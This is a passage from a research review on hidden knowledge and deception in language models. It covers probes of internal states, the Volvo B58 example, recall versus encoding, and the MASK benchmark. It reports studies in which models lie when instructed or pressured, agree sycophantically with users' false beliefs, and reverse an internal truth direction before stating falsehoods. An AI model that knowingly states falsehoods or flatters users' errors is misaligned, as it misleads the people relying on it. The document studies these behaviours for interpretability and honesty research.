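The internal score came from a linear probe, which multiplies each number in the model's internal states by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the sum into a probability that the answer is correct. The probe was trained on 2,000 other questions, each with one right and one wrong answer.

The probe beat all three external scores for every model and every type of question. On average, its K was 40 percent higher than the best external score's, equivalent to a rise from 0.5 to 0.7. The gap was 57 percent for Gemma but only 14 percent for Llama.

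P(True) was the best external score throughout, and it explains why Llama's gap was so small. Llama was much better at judging a proposed answer than at producing one. A user could discover this without a probe, but only if she already had the right answer to ask about.

### The Volvo B58

Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemma, "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The Volvo B58 is a bus made by Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine also called the B58. The researchers report the scores of six answers, two of them correct.

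| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |

Pairing each of the two correct answers with each of the four incorrect ones gives eight pairs. Output probability places "Volvo" above every wrong answer except "BMW", but it places "Volvo Buses" last, so it ranks three pairs correctly and K is 0.375. Adjusting for length reduces that to two. P(True) ranks five correctly, because "Volvo Buses" only ties with "BMW Group" and a tie does not count. The probe ranks all eight correctly.

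The example also shows that a perfect ranking doesn't require high scores or wide margins. The probe's highest score is 0.465, so if its scores are read as probabilities, every answer on the list is more likely wrong than right. "Volvo" scores only 0.015 higher than "BMW Group". A rule that used no information from inside Gemma could do equally well here by preferring answers that share a word with the question. The researchers removed questions that contained the whole reference answer, so word-matching probably explains little of their overall result, but it could explain this case.

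### Correct answers that never came up

For 56 percent of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. The researchers had added the reference answer, and in 9 percent of questions the probe scored it above every incorrect one, although the model had never generated it.

They also made a stricter count, which came to 7.2 percent. To be included, a question had to meet three conditions:

- No correct answer, in any wording, appeared in the 1,000 samples.
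- The model gave the reference answer a probability below 1 percent.
- The probe ranked every pair rightly.

The probability condition excludes almost no cases that meet the sampling condition, because 1,000 draws would miss an answer with a 1 percent probability only about once in 23,000 tries. The Volvo question fails the stricter test because "Volvo" is correct and did appear.

The 7.2 percent is about one in eight of the questions on which every sample was wrong. Judging by the number of answers the researchers labelled, the marriage questions drew an average of more than 200 different answers each. A random ranking would seldom put the right one first, so luck is an unlikely explanation.

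But for most questions, the probe found no such knowledge. Even when the list always included a correct answer, the probe ranked one first only 32 percent of the time. Without the added answers, choosing the one the probe scored highest out of 1,000 samples gave 23.7 percent accuracy, compared with 21.2 percent for greedy decoding. The experiment is therefore evidence of such knowledge for only a minority of facts in three fairly small models.

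### What else a probe could be reading

A probe is a trained classifier, so some of its accuracy may come from its own training rather than from information in the model. To check for this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang gave each word in a vocabulary a random label and trained the same kind of probe to predict those labels (*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, 2019). A probe that does well at this can memorize arbitrary pairings, so its success on a real task is weaker evidence about the model.

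Gekhman and colleagues did not run a control task, but they have a good reply to this objection. They used a linear probe, which can memorize less than a larger network, and filtered out training questions containing facts that appeared in the test. A probe trained on other people's marriages cannot learn whom a new person married, so if its ranking depends on that fact, the fact has to come from the model.

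The probe could still be reading something in the model other than truth. This problem is best known from a method that Collin Burns and colleagues introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2023). They wanted to find what a model takes to be true without telling the probe any answers. For each yes-or-no question they wrote one version answered "yes", x⁺, and one answered "no", x⁻. They then trained a probe p to minimize

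[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + [min(p(x⁺), p(x⁻))]².

The left-hand term pushes the two probabilities to add up to 1, as the probabilities of a statement and its negation should. The right-hand term stops the probe from assigning 50 percent to every statement. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was about 4 percentage points more accurate on average than the models' own answers, and it stayed accurate when prompts led a model to answer wrongly.

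Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues showed in *Challenges with Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery* (2023) that properties other than truth also satisfy this formula. Any property h that is 1 for some questions and 0 for the rest, such as whether the question mentions a banana, satisfies it if p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h. The left-hand term is then zero, and so is the right-hand term, because one of the two probabilities is always 0. When the researchers added irrelevant words to the prompts, the method often picked up which word they had added. When they added the opinion of a character named Alice, it often picked up that opinion.

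This proof does not apply to the probe in *Inside-Out*, which learned from answers marked right and wrong. Labels rule out properties unrelated to correctness, but they can't rule out a property that happened to accompany correctness in the training questions. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann raised this problem in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023). They found that probes trained on plain factual statements did badly on simple negations of those statements. A probe that tracked truth should have classified the negations correctly, since adding "not" to a true statement makes it false. They concluded that the probes had found a property that coincides with truth only on familiar material. That property might be whether a statement is widely believed.

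Gekhman and colleagues guarded against one confusion of this kind. A probe may learn to recognize familiar questions if the right answers in its training data come from questions that the model knows and the wrong ones from questions that it doesn't. To prevent this, they took both the right and the wrong answers from questions that the model had answered correctly. K also compares answers to the same question, so a signal that the question is familiar would raise all the scores together and leave the ranking unchanged. But the test questions were of the same four types as the training questions, and none tested negation, so the study doesn't answer Levinstein and Herrmann's objection.

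*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) reports evidence that a model's internal states mostly reflect whether it is recalling something, not whether the result is true. A model that has often seen Barack Obama's name near "Chicago" may rightly say that he studied there and wrongly say that he was born there. Both answers draw on the same association. To find such errors, the researchers blocked the flow of information from the subject's name to the point where the model answers. They classed an error as driven by an association with the subject if this changed the output probabilities more than it did on average for correct answers.

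With Llama-3-8B, about 16 percent of the errors were driven by association. Existing detectors scored between 0.48 and 0.69 at separating these errors from correct answers, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored between 0.86 and 0.93 for the other errors. Errors driven by association were more common for well-known subjects, which people presumably ask about more often.

Some of the resemblance arises because the researchers selected errors that depended on the subject's name at least as much as correct answers typically do. They acknowledge this, and report the same resemblance when they disturbed other parts of the computation. Their result makes it harder to attribute the success of the probe in *Inside-Out* to recall alone. If Gemma associates both Volvo and BMW with "B58", a probe that detected only recall would have trouble telling them apart. Where the probe ranks the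 right answer above all the wrong answers the model tends to give, it is probably detecting something more specific than recall.

### Whether the answer has already reached the output

In their critique *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) accept that probes can find correct verdicts behind wrong answers, but they place the failure much later in the computation. They gave Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 600 million weights, 1,200 logic problems and asked whether the candidate conclusion in each one followed. Half of the conclusions did, but the model answered "yes" every time, so its answers contained no information about which were valid. Yet a linear probe, tested on argument structures absent from its training data, scored a valid conclusion higher than an invalid one in 96 percent of comparisons.

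The researchers then looked at the model's own scores for the two words immediately before it answered. Let

m = score(YES) − score(NO).

When the model has to choose between the two words, it answers "yes" if m is above zero. Because m was above zero for all 1,200 problems, it answered "yes" every time. But m was higher for the valid conclusion in 89 percent of comparisons, so most of the information had reached the output. The model lost it when choosing a word, because the average m was 4.6 standard deviations above the cut-off of zero. Moving the cut-off raised accuracy from 50 to 81 percent. Putting four worked examples in the prompt had nearly the same effect because it brought the average m down to the cut-off. In a model with 8 billion weights, the probe's lead over m shrank from about 8 percentage points to less than one.

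Villuri and colleagues conclude that most of what earlier work called hidden knowledge is already in the output scores. Their diagnosis is convincing for their own task but applies less easily to *Inside-Out*, because K depends only on the order of the scores, which a misplaced cut-off does not change. Gekhman and colleagues also calculated P(True) from the model's scores for two option letters, so it ranks answers in the same order as the difference between those scores. They had therefore already compared their probe with something very like m, and the probe still did better.

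A version of P(True) that used words instead of letters might also have closed part of the gap. P(True) used "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect, and Villuri and colleagues found that larger models could connect arbitrary letters with the wrong verdicts. With one arrangement of letters, a model with 4 billion weights was almost perfectly wrong, although it did well with words such as "yes" and "no". P(True) can't have been reversed in general, since it was the best external score.

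Villuri and colleagues also tested what happens when models write their own conclusions instead of judging someone else's. Ten features of the visible text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness better than the models' internal states did. For the 4-billion-weight model, the features scored 0.947 and the probe 0.818, on the same scale from 0.5 to 1. The features did better because the models often failed by writing fragments, which are easy to recognize as wrong from the text alone.

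Short names give a probe fewer cues from wording, but the probe in *Inside-Out* may have had a similar shortcut. Its wrong training answers were sampled at temperature 2, which tends to produce strange text, while its right ones came from greedy decoding, so it could have learned partly to prefer well-formed names. That preference would not help it reject a wrong answer as ordinary as "BMW", and to get a perfect score it must rank right answers above every wrong one. But Gekhman and colleagues report no baseline that uses wording alone, which is the most useful control a replication could add.

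These logic problems are artificial, and the prompt contains everything the model needs. A model that fails to recall who wrote a book may be failing at a different stage.

### Facts that surface in the right context

*LUMOS* points out that researchers who train probes rarely check what a model saw in training. Without that check, it is hard to tell whether a model that answers wrongly knows the fact or never learned it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) chose facts that models had probably seen in training, and they needed no access to internal states. They used 2,150 facts from Wikipedia to test 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, which were among the strongest available in late 2025.

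One of their passages describes the Scottish band Love and Money, which three former members of Friends Again formed with the bassist Bobby Paterson. To test whether a model has stored this fact, the researchers give it the passage up to the bassist's name and ask it to continue. In another version, they follow the passage with a direct question about the name. They don't allow the model to reason before answering, because it might then work the answer out. They draw eight responses to each prompt and calculate

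g(q) = correct / (correct + incorrect).

A fact counts as encoded if g(q) is above one half for at least one of these two prompts.

The test for knowing a fact is much harder. The researchers remove the passage and ask four questions. Two ask who the bassist was, in different words, and the other two ask the reverse, which band he formed with those musicians. The model counts as knowing the fact only if g(q) is above one half for all four. The table shows the percentage of facts in each category for five of the models.

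| Model | Encoded | Encoded and known without reasoning | Encoded and known only with reasoning | Encoded but not known even with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1 | 72.2 | 14.9 | 10.9 |
| GPT-5 | 95.3 | 61.6 | 21.5 | 12.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1 | 56.6 | 17.9 | 17.6 |
| Gemma 3, 27 billion weights | 76.4 | 36.2 | 8.6 | 31.6 |
| Gemma 3, 1 billion weights | 14.3 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 13.0 |

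GPT-5 had stored about a third of the facts without being able to recall them reliably when it had to answer at once. Larger Gemma models stored far more facts than smaller ones, but they also had more stored facts they could not recall. Obscurity mainly affected recall. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 99.5 percent of the facts from the most visited fifth of the pages and 94.5 percent from the least visited fifth. Without reasoning, it could recall 84.6 percent of the popular facts it had stored, but only 63.3 percent of the obscure ones.

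The two definitions make the gap look wider than a user would find it. A model counts as having encoded a fact if it succeeds once, but as knowing the fact only if it succeeds all four times. A model that always names the bassist when asked about the band, but can't name the band when asked about the bassist, does not know the fact by this standard. The larger models failed only the reverse questions for 40 to 50 percent of the facts they were counted as not knowing. When the researchers offered four possible answers, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones. This suggests that the models had stored the connection and could recognize it in both directions, but could often produce it in only one.

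The encoding test also gives the model a lot of help. The passages average 116 words, and some may allow a good guess even without reasoning, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable answers. Testing the models on passages about events after their training, which they could not have memorized, would show how often they can guess the answer from the passage.

Calderon and colleagues suggest that the hidden knowledge found by probes may depend on context. If so, the right prompt could bring it out without anyone looking inside the model. This is plausible for some of the answers that never appeared in 1,000 samples, because all the samples for a question came from the same prompt. Nobody has yet tested this by taking the questions in the 7.2 percent and giving the models a passage that leads up to each answer.

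### Reasoning as a way to recall

Reasoning recovered about 64 percent of the facts that GPT-5 had encoded but could not recall immediately, and about 58 percent of such facts for Gemini 3 Pro. The share was between 40 and 65 percent for all the models trained to reason. Reasoning recovered less than 20 percent of the facts that these models had not encoded.

It is odd that reasoning helps with a question about a bassist's name, which requires no working out. Calderon and colleagues consider three explanations. Reasoning might make the answers more varied, so that one is more likely to be right by luck. It might let the model infer the answer from other facts. Or it might help the model retrieve a stored fact, as a person may remember a name by thinking about where she last heard it. More variety can't explain the results for models trained to reason, because those models also became more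 consistently right across their eight responses. Inference is harder to exclude, but retrieval fits better with single-step questions and with the large difference between encoded and other facts. When prompted to reason, Gemma 3 models, which were not trained to reason, more often produced at least one right answer but were less consistently right.

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, likewise found that reasoning brings out answers to simple factual questions that are otherwise practically out of reach. But when a model invents facts while reasoning, its final answer is more likely to be wrong. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models did better on trivia questions when the prompt told them to think step by step, and that further training can improve recall through reasoning.

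If a little reasoning would have recovered the fact, a developer who turns reasoning off to save money has a weaker excuse for the error, which strengthens a complaint of negligence. These results don't support a charge of deception, because a model that recovers a fact as soon as it can reason seems to have failed to recall it rather than concealed it.

### Whether ranking an answer is knowing it

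Even if a probe ranks the right answer first and survives every control, a sceptic can say that the model only recognises the answer. A quiz contestant who picks the right name out of four may have eliminated the others, and we wouldn't say that she had been withholding the name. Gekhman and colleagues partly anticipate this objection. They point out that judging a single answer to be wrong doesn't require knowing the right one, and argue that ranking the right answer above every plausible rival is much better evidence of knowledge. However, they did not test whether the model also knew related facts, as someone who knows that Paris is the capital of France should also know that Paris is in France.

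Some philosophers doubt that a bare language model can believe anything. Murray Shanahan argued in *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022) that such a model only predicts sequences of words, and that the word "belief" properly applies to systems that can check what they hold against the world. Levinstein and Herrmann, though critical of existing probes, reject the idea that training for prediction rules out belief. Natural selection rewards survival and reproduction, not true beliefs, but animals that track the truth often survive better. A model may likewise predict text better if it tracks what is true.

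Others treat belief as a matter of degree. Eric Schwitzgebel's *In-Between Believing* (2001) discusses a man who slowly forgets the surname of someone he knew at college. At first he can always recall the name. Later he can recall it only sometimes, or only recognize it in a list, and eventually he forgets it completely. Schwitzgebel holds that believing something means having a whole set of dispositions to say, do and infer certain things, and that a person with only some of them is in between believing and not believing. In the middle years there may be no correct yes-or-no answer to whether the man knows the surname.

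This account fits the evidence well. GPT-5 can complete a passage about a band but may miss a question about its bassist, and Gemma writes "BMW" while its internal states favour "Volvo Buses". K also allows for degrees of knowledge between 0 and 1. But the account alone cannot settle whether the gap is deception, because both the functional account in Chen and colleagues' survey and the narrow definition in *Honesty Is the Best Policy* depend on what the deceiver believes. If Gemma consistently acted on "BMW", say by ordering spare parts from BMW, Ward and colleagues' behavioural test would count it as believing that BMW makes the B58, whatever a probe found. Gemma would then be mistaken about the bus and could not be deceiving anyone about it.

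Herrmann and Levinstein proposed a standard for the internal states themselves in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). A representation has to meet four requirements, each to a sufficient degree, before it counts as something like a belief:

- **Accuracy.** It should be right about facts that the model could be expected to know. The probe in *Inside-Out* meets this better than any external score, though only for some of the questions.
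- **Coherence.** It should respect logic, so that a statement and its negation don't both come out true. Gekhman and colleagues did not test this, and the failures on negated statements suggest that many probes would not pass.
- **Uniformity.** It should work in the same way across subjects. One probe served for marriages, manufacturers, record labels and books, which is encouraging, but it had training examples of all four.
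- **Use.** The model should rely on the representation when it produces its output. A probe takes its reading from outside, so it would give the same score to "Volvo Buses" even if nothing later in Gemma's computation made use of that information.

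## Whether the unsaid knowledge is at work in a wrong answer

A model may hold the right answer in its internal states and still give a wrong one for reasons unrelated to that knowledge. Two pupils might both write in an exam that Sydney is the capital of Australia. The first had once read about Canberra but didn't think of it. The second thought of Canberra, decided not to give the right answer, and looked for another Australian city. Only the second pupil used what he knew to get the question wrong, and is much closer to deceiving the examiner.

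For a language model, the corresponding question is whether a representation of the truth helps to produce the false answer. A probe can't answer it, because it only reads the internal states. In 2020, people discussing Yudkowsky's bounty proposed two tests that require only the model's output.

### A clever speaker and a dull one

One commenter proposed comparing the probability GPT-3 gives the correct answer when the speaker is a clever character and when the speaker is a dull one. The commenter thought that a notably higher probability for the clever character would mean GPT-3 was holding back. The commenter also wanted to repeat the comparison with harder and harder problems. The gap should close once a problem is too hard for the model whoever is speaking, which would show the limit of what it can solve without writing out the steps.

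Here is an invented example. The question is whether 91 is a prime number, and the correct answer is no, because 91 is 7 times 13. A model gives "no" a probability of 80 percent when the speaker is a professor of mathematics, and 30 percent when he is a boy who hates arithmetic. Two quite different processes could produce these figures:

- Model A factorises 91 for both speakers. When the boy is speaking, a later step moves probability from "no" to "yes".
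- Model B factorises 91 only for the professor. For the boy it goes by the look of the number, and 91 looks prime.

Only model A works out the truth and then discards it. Both models have the same gap of 50 percentage points, so the gap does not distinguish them, and harder problems would not either.

Model A also needs some representation of the boy's ignorance. Another participant suggested testing for this by introducing a character who speaks no French, chatting with him in English, and then switching to French. If he replies in fluent French, the model probably isn't keeping track of what he knows. Someone had already tried a similar test on GPT-3, using a character named Bob who pretends to read a French book without knowing any French. GPT-3 took account of Bob's ignorance in about 20 to 30 percent of its continuations. So it could sometimes represent what a character doesn't know,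 but this isn't evidence that it worked out the right answer before writing the character's wrong one.

### Wrong more often than chance

The other proposal was to look for a prompt that makes GPT-3 get true-or-false questions wrong far more often than chance. A model that does this might be working out the truth and giving the opposite answer. The commenter who suggested it hoped that a careful design could rule out every other explanation.

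In a second invented example, a model playing John judges 40 strings of brackets, half of them balanced, and gets only 4 right. Someone flipping a coin would score that low about once in 11 million tries. Reversing John's answers would give a score of 90 percent, so the answers contain information about which strings are balanced.

Yet the model may never have matched an opening bracket with its partner. A string with an odd number of brackets can't be balanced, and 16 of the 20 unbalanced strings in this example are odd. The model follows a mistaken rule that odd strings are balanced and even ones are not, so it gets those 16 wrong, along with all 20 balanced strings, which are even. It is right only about the four unbalanced strings that are even. A tester can prevent this by using only even strings, but she has to think of the rule first. Quizzes about popular misconceptions have a similar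 weakness, because a model that repeats what most people believe will fail nearly every question without using the truth.

The real John got 18 of 32 right. A score of ten or fewer would have suggested that GPT-3 was avoiding the right answers, since a guesser scores that low only 2.5 percent of the time. His score gives no sign of this, but a model that worked out every answer and then gave wrong answers to half the questions would also look like a guesser.

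A below-chance score that survives these checks is better evidence than a gap between two characters, because information about the truth must have influenced the answers. It doesn't show why the model avoided the truth. The model may simply have been following a prompt to give wrong answers.

### False examples in the prompt

In *Overthinking the Truth*, Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) looked inside models while they were learning to give wrong answers. They showed each model a list of classified examples and asked it to classify a new item. The labels were all correct in some prompts and consistently wrong in others, so that every vegetable might be labeled "sport". GPT-J, a text predictor with 6 billion weights, averaged 66 percent accuracy over 14 sets of texts after correct examples and 37 percent after false ones. It was not just confused, because on tasks with more than two labels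 it increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples had taught.

To see how the wrong answer developed, the researchers used a method called the logit lens. It applies the model's last step, which scores every token, to the list of numbers h(ℓ) from an earlier layer ℓ:

scores(ℓ) = W · normalize(h(ℓ)),

where W is the model's own final multiplication. This gives the answer that the model would produce if it skipped the remaining layers. Unlike a probe, the method needs no training, and it detects only information in a form that the model itself can turn into an answer.

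In the early layers, GPT-J's accuracy was about the same after correct and false examples. For all but two of the sets of texts, the two accuracies diverged between layers 13 and 14, then rose with correct examples and fell with false ones. When the examples were false, switching off everything after layer 16 raised GPT-J's average accuracy from 37 to 48 percent. Switching off only the attention heads in those layers worked just as well.

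Halawi and his co-authors then looked for the attention heads responsible. When the new item was "beet", certain late heads attended to the labels that followed "tomato", "garlic" and "kale", and made the model more likely to output those labels. Removing the five heads that did this most, about 1 percent of the total, reduced the accuracy gap between correct and false examples by an average of 38.9 percent. It barely lowered accuracy after correct examples, and removing five random heads barely reduced the gap. The researchers chose the heads using a single artificial task, so the effect of removing them on the 14 real tasks is good evidence that these heads copy labels in general.

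These heads have to pick out the earlier vegetables in the prompt to give "beet" the label "sport", so GPT-J's information about what a beet is helps produce the wrong answer. But the heads would copy a correct label in the same way, so the mechanism doesn't need to represent "sport" as false, and it shows no sign of an aim to mislead.

There is less evidence that GPT-J first favours the true label and then switches to another. Some support comes from one task in which the researchers replaced "Positive" and "Negative" with the meaningless labels "A" and "B". The intermediate layers then no longer beat chance after false examples, so their early advantage depended on what the labels meant. However, even the improved accuracy was only 48 percent, so for many items the middle layers did not favour the right label either. Removing the five heads also left most of the gap in place. Halawi and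 colleagues suggest that they may have missed some of the relevant components, or that setting a head's output to zero disturbs the rest of the computation.

### Interventions on instructed lies

More recent work changes the internal states of models that give false answers when told to. In activation patching, researchers run a model on two prompts, save internal states from one run, and copy some of them into the other. If the answer changes, it depends on the copied states. A cruder method sets a component's output to zero.

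*Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) reports that zeroing certain components in layers 1 to 15 of a model told to lie often made it tell the truth again. Much of the preparation for the lie took place at fixed chat-format tokens that carry no content of their own. The model combined the subject of the question with the instruction to lie at these tokens, then used the result at the final token, at around layer 13. The model could evidently access the truth during these runs. But zeroing components that carry the instruction to lie may make the model behave as if it had never received that instruction, in which case it would naturally tell the truth. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that the model used the truth to construct the lie.

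Yang, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *Representations in Motion*, come closer to showing this. They gave Llama-3.1-8B true and false statements and told it either to judge them honestly or to lie. For each layer, they averaged the internal states for the true statements and for the false ones and took the difference,

d = mean(true) − mean(false),

which is a direction pointing from falsehood to truth. They computed d separately for honest and lying runs and measured the cosine of the angle between the two directions. A cosine of 1 means that they are parallel, and −1 means that they are opposite.

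The honest and lying directions were nearly parallel in the early layers. The lying direction began to turn away in the middle layers and was almost opposite by the later ones. So a model told to lie first separates true statements from false ones much as an honest model does, then reverses the direction. The pattern held across many wordings of the instruction and when the prompt told the model to agree with a user's mistaken opinion.

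Some of the reversal is expected, because a model about to write "False" after a true statement will have states in its later layers that prepare for that word, whatever happened earlier. The agreement in the earlier layers is more informative, because it shows that the lying model had separated true from false before the reversal.

Yang and her co-authors also compared questions the model reliably got right with questions it got wrong in at least eight of ten attempts without being told to lie. On the questions it got wrong, its internal states separated true from false less well, and no single direction described the difference. This supports the distinction between the two pupils, since a model that lies when told to seems to start from a clear representation of the truth, while a model that doesn't know the answer seems to lack that representation.

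Yang and colleagues took the average output of individual attention heads in lying runs and inserted it into honest runs. Most heads had little effect, but a handful in the middle layers moved the answer towards the lie, and the direction of truth reversed as well. Inserting the outputs of the same number of randomly chosen heads changed almost nothing. Yang and colleagues say that the lie and the reversal seem to share a cause, but that they have not shown that the reversal produces the lie.

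### Agreement with a mistaken user

Models also give false answers to please people, a tendency called sycophancy. When a user says she thinks Sydney is the capital of Australia, a model may agree because it doesn't detect the error, or it may detect the error and agree anyway. Pandey (2026) argues for the second explanation in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*.

Pandey ranked the attention heads in twelve open-weight models in two ways. The first ranking measured how much each head's output differed between prompts with a correct user opinion and prompts with a wrong one. The second did the same for true and false statements with no user opinion, using different facts. The two rankings shared between 40 and 87 percent of their top heads, far more than expected by chance. The shared heads seem to respond to falsehood whether or not a user is involved.

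Silencing the shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised its rate of agreement with false beliefs from 28 to 81 percent but barely changed its accuracy at judging bare statements, which went from 69 to 70 percent. The heads therefore help the model avoid agreeing with a mistaken user, and the knowledge needed to judge a bare statement must also be available elsewhere. A similar check on Qwen3-8B is uninformative because its accuracy was 50 percent before and after, no better than guessing on true-or-false questions.

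This is strong evidence that a representation of the error affects the answer, but in the honest direction, since the model agrees more without it. When Gemma agrees with a false belief, the signal may have been present but outweighed by something stronger, as Pandey concludes, or it may have been weak or absent. The silencing experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, because most of its effect came from conversations in which Gemma had previously resisted the user.

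Further training can reduce sycophancy while leaving these heads in place. Llama-3.1-70B agreed with false beliefs 39 percent of the time. Llama-3.3-70B, which Meta later made from the same base model, did so 3.5 percent of the time. Removing the sycophancy direction from the internal states raised agreement by 10.5 percentage points in the older model and by 27 in the newer one. The newer model apparently relies more on a signal that the older one already had. Pandey uses "lying" for a measurable difference between true and false assertions and makes no claim about intent.

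Some wrong answers involve neither an instruction nor a user to please. In *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), models answered questions about which of two things causes the other, where the right answer went against common sense. They often answered wrongly in a yes-or-no format but were almost always right when choosing between two labelled options. The researchers took 42 questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong and replaced its internal state near the end of the computation with one saved from a question it had got right. This corrected 24 answers, compared with 13 when they inserted a random state. The inserted state may have carried the other question's answer, so the result is weak evidence about whether the model used its own knowledge of the causes.

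A cleaner design copies states between two versions of a model while both read the same text. *Represented but misread* (2026) does this with versions from different stages of a model's training, copying states either at the tokens of the text or at the tokens of the question that follows it. Copying at the text changes how the model represents what it has read, while copying at the question changes how it uses that representation. Comparing the effects can show whether a model has lost information or still has it but no longer uses it.

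### The MASK benchmark

These experiments need access to a model's internal states, which companies rarely give to outsiders. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) designed a test of lying that needs only a model's answers. They wanted to separate honesty from accuracy, because many earlier tests of "honesty" gave higher scores to models that knew more.

MASK has 1,500 examples, each based on a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5 percent (it was 11.4 percent). The test establishes what the model believes by asking about the proposition three times in neutral terms. For yes-or-no propositions, it adds two questions about related details. If the answers conflict, the researchers record that the model has no belief about the proposition, so nothing it says about it can count as a lie.

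A separate prompt, written by a person, then pressures the model to state something false, for example by asking for a press statement on behalf of a client who would benefit from a lower figure. Another language model records which answer each response gives to the proposition, and a program compares the results. The model lies if its statement under pressure (S) differs from its belief (B), and it is inaccurate if B differs from the truth (T). The poverty example has four possible outcomes.

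| Belief when asked neutrally | Statement under pressure | Accurate? | Lie? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 5 percent | Above 5 percent | Yes | No |
| Above 5 percent | Not above 5 percent | Yes | Yes |
| Not above 5 percent | Not above 5 percent | No | No |
| Not above 5 percent | Above 5 percent | No | Yes |

In the last row, the model's statement is true, but MASK counts it as a lie because the model believes the opposite. This matches the traditional definition of lying, under which the liar only has to believe that her statement is false.

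Ren and his co-authors tested 30 models. Grok 2 lied in 63.0 percent of the examples, GPT-4o in 44.5 percent and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 26.6 percent. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). These figures date from March 2025 and shouldn't be read as rates for current assistants, because companies have released several generations of models since then.

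The honesty score is 1 minus the share of lies, so a model also gets credit for evading the question or having no settled belief. None of the leading models was openly honest in more than 46 percent of examples, so at least 27 points of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score of 73.4 came from cases where it neither lied nor said what it believed. Small differences between models also mean little, because the automatic verdicts agreed with human labels on only 86.4 percent of a sample of 150.

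MASK's examples differ in how much they resemble ordinary lying. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds. Some are questions about well-known facts or about facts that the prompt has given the model in confidence, and some test whether the model will repeat an earlier falsehood. Others are requests to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods, or write disinformation. A model that continues a false draft may be imitating the draft's author, much as GPT-3 continued John's mistakes. MASK leaves out omission, so it does not cover the insider trader who keeps a tip out of a report.

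Like the comparison of clever and dull speakers, MASK puts one question in two contexts. Its repeated checks are much better evidence that the model has the knowledge, but they don't show that the model used it while writing the false statement. GPT-4o's later reports of whether it had lied matched MASK's verdicts in 83.6 percent of cases, but a model could produce such a report just by rereading the conversation.

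Yang and colleagues filled part of this gap by looking inside Llama-3.1-8B during MASK scenarios. The prompts gave the model a role and a goal, such as a salesperson who wants to close a deal, but didn't tell it to lie. The direction of truth turned in these runs too. A classifier trained on instructed lies and honest answers sorted the role-play runs into lies, truthful answers and honest controls with 68 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent by chance. That is well short of a reliable lie detector, but it suggests that lying for a goal and lying on instruction share some internal processing.

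### From using the truth to having a purpose

In the broad sense of deception, a model deceives if its answers regularly leave readers with false beliefs, whether or not the truth played any part in producing those answers. MASK shows that many models will write false statements when the prompt gives them a reason to, but it doesn't measure whether readers believe them. Whether these lies are deceptive in the broad sense depends on how often people would believe them. Sycophancy is the better example for defenders of this sense who count only errors that track what people will accept, because the answer changes with the user's opinion.

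Deception in the narrow sense also requires that the false belief serve a purpose. Evidence that a model separated true from false before it lied supports the claim that it knew better, which the traditional definition requires, but does not show that the model had such a purpose. Ren and colleagues include intent in their definition of lying, but they built it into the scenarios and did not test for it. If a model writes a misleading press statement for a client who wants one, the client clearly has a purpose, but the model may only be following instructions.

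Yang and colleagues' control task illustrates the same difficulty. They asked the model whether an object was on the left or the right from the point of view of someone facing another way. Internally, the model first separated left from right and then reversed the direction, as it had done with true and false when lying. But a correct answer to this question deceives nobody. Reversing a representation is a general skill, which a model also needs to write a fictional liar or to fail a test on request.

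Ward and colleagues' definition of intention suggests an experiment that would better test whether a false claim serves a purpose. In an invented example, a sales assistant overstates a battery's life in 60 of 100 conversations. The tester then changes the prompt so that the customer has already paid and can't return the battery. If the assistant still exaggerates in 55 conversations, it is probably playing a pushy salesman out of habit. If the number falls to 5, the exaggeration was mostly a means to the sale. To meet Shi and colleagues' stricter test for strategic deception, researchers would also have to find a representation of the customer being misled, alter it, and see the false claim disappear. Yang and colleagues and Pandey looked for representations of what is true, not of what the listener will come to believe.

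## Whether a model can tell that it knows more than it says

A model that answers "I don't know" makes a claim about itself. The claim is a sincere mistake if the model holds the answer but cannot detect that it does, and a lie in the traditional sense if the model can detect the answer and denies having it in order to mislead. In both cases, the user reads the same words and a probe would find the answer in the model's internal states.

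### People who misjudge what they know

In 1966, the psychologists Roger Brown and David McNeill read students the definitions of rare words and asked for the words. One definition described an instrument sailors use to measure the height of the sun and stars. Some students thought of "sextant" at once, some had no idea, and others felt the word was about to come to them. This last group often offered similar words, such as "secant" and "sexton", and guessed the first letter correctly 57 percent of the time. Their guesses are evidence that a student who says "I know it, but I can't think of it" is telling the truth.

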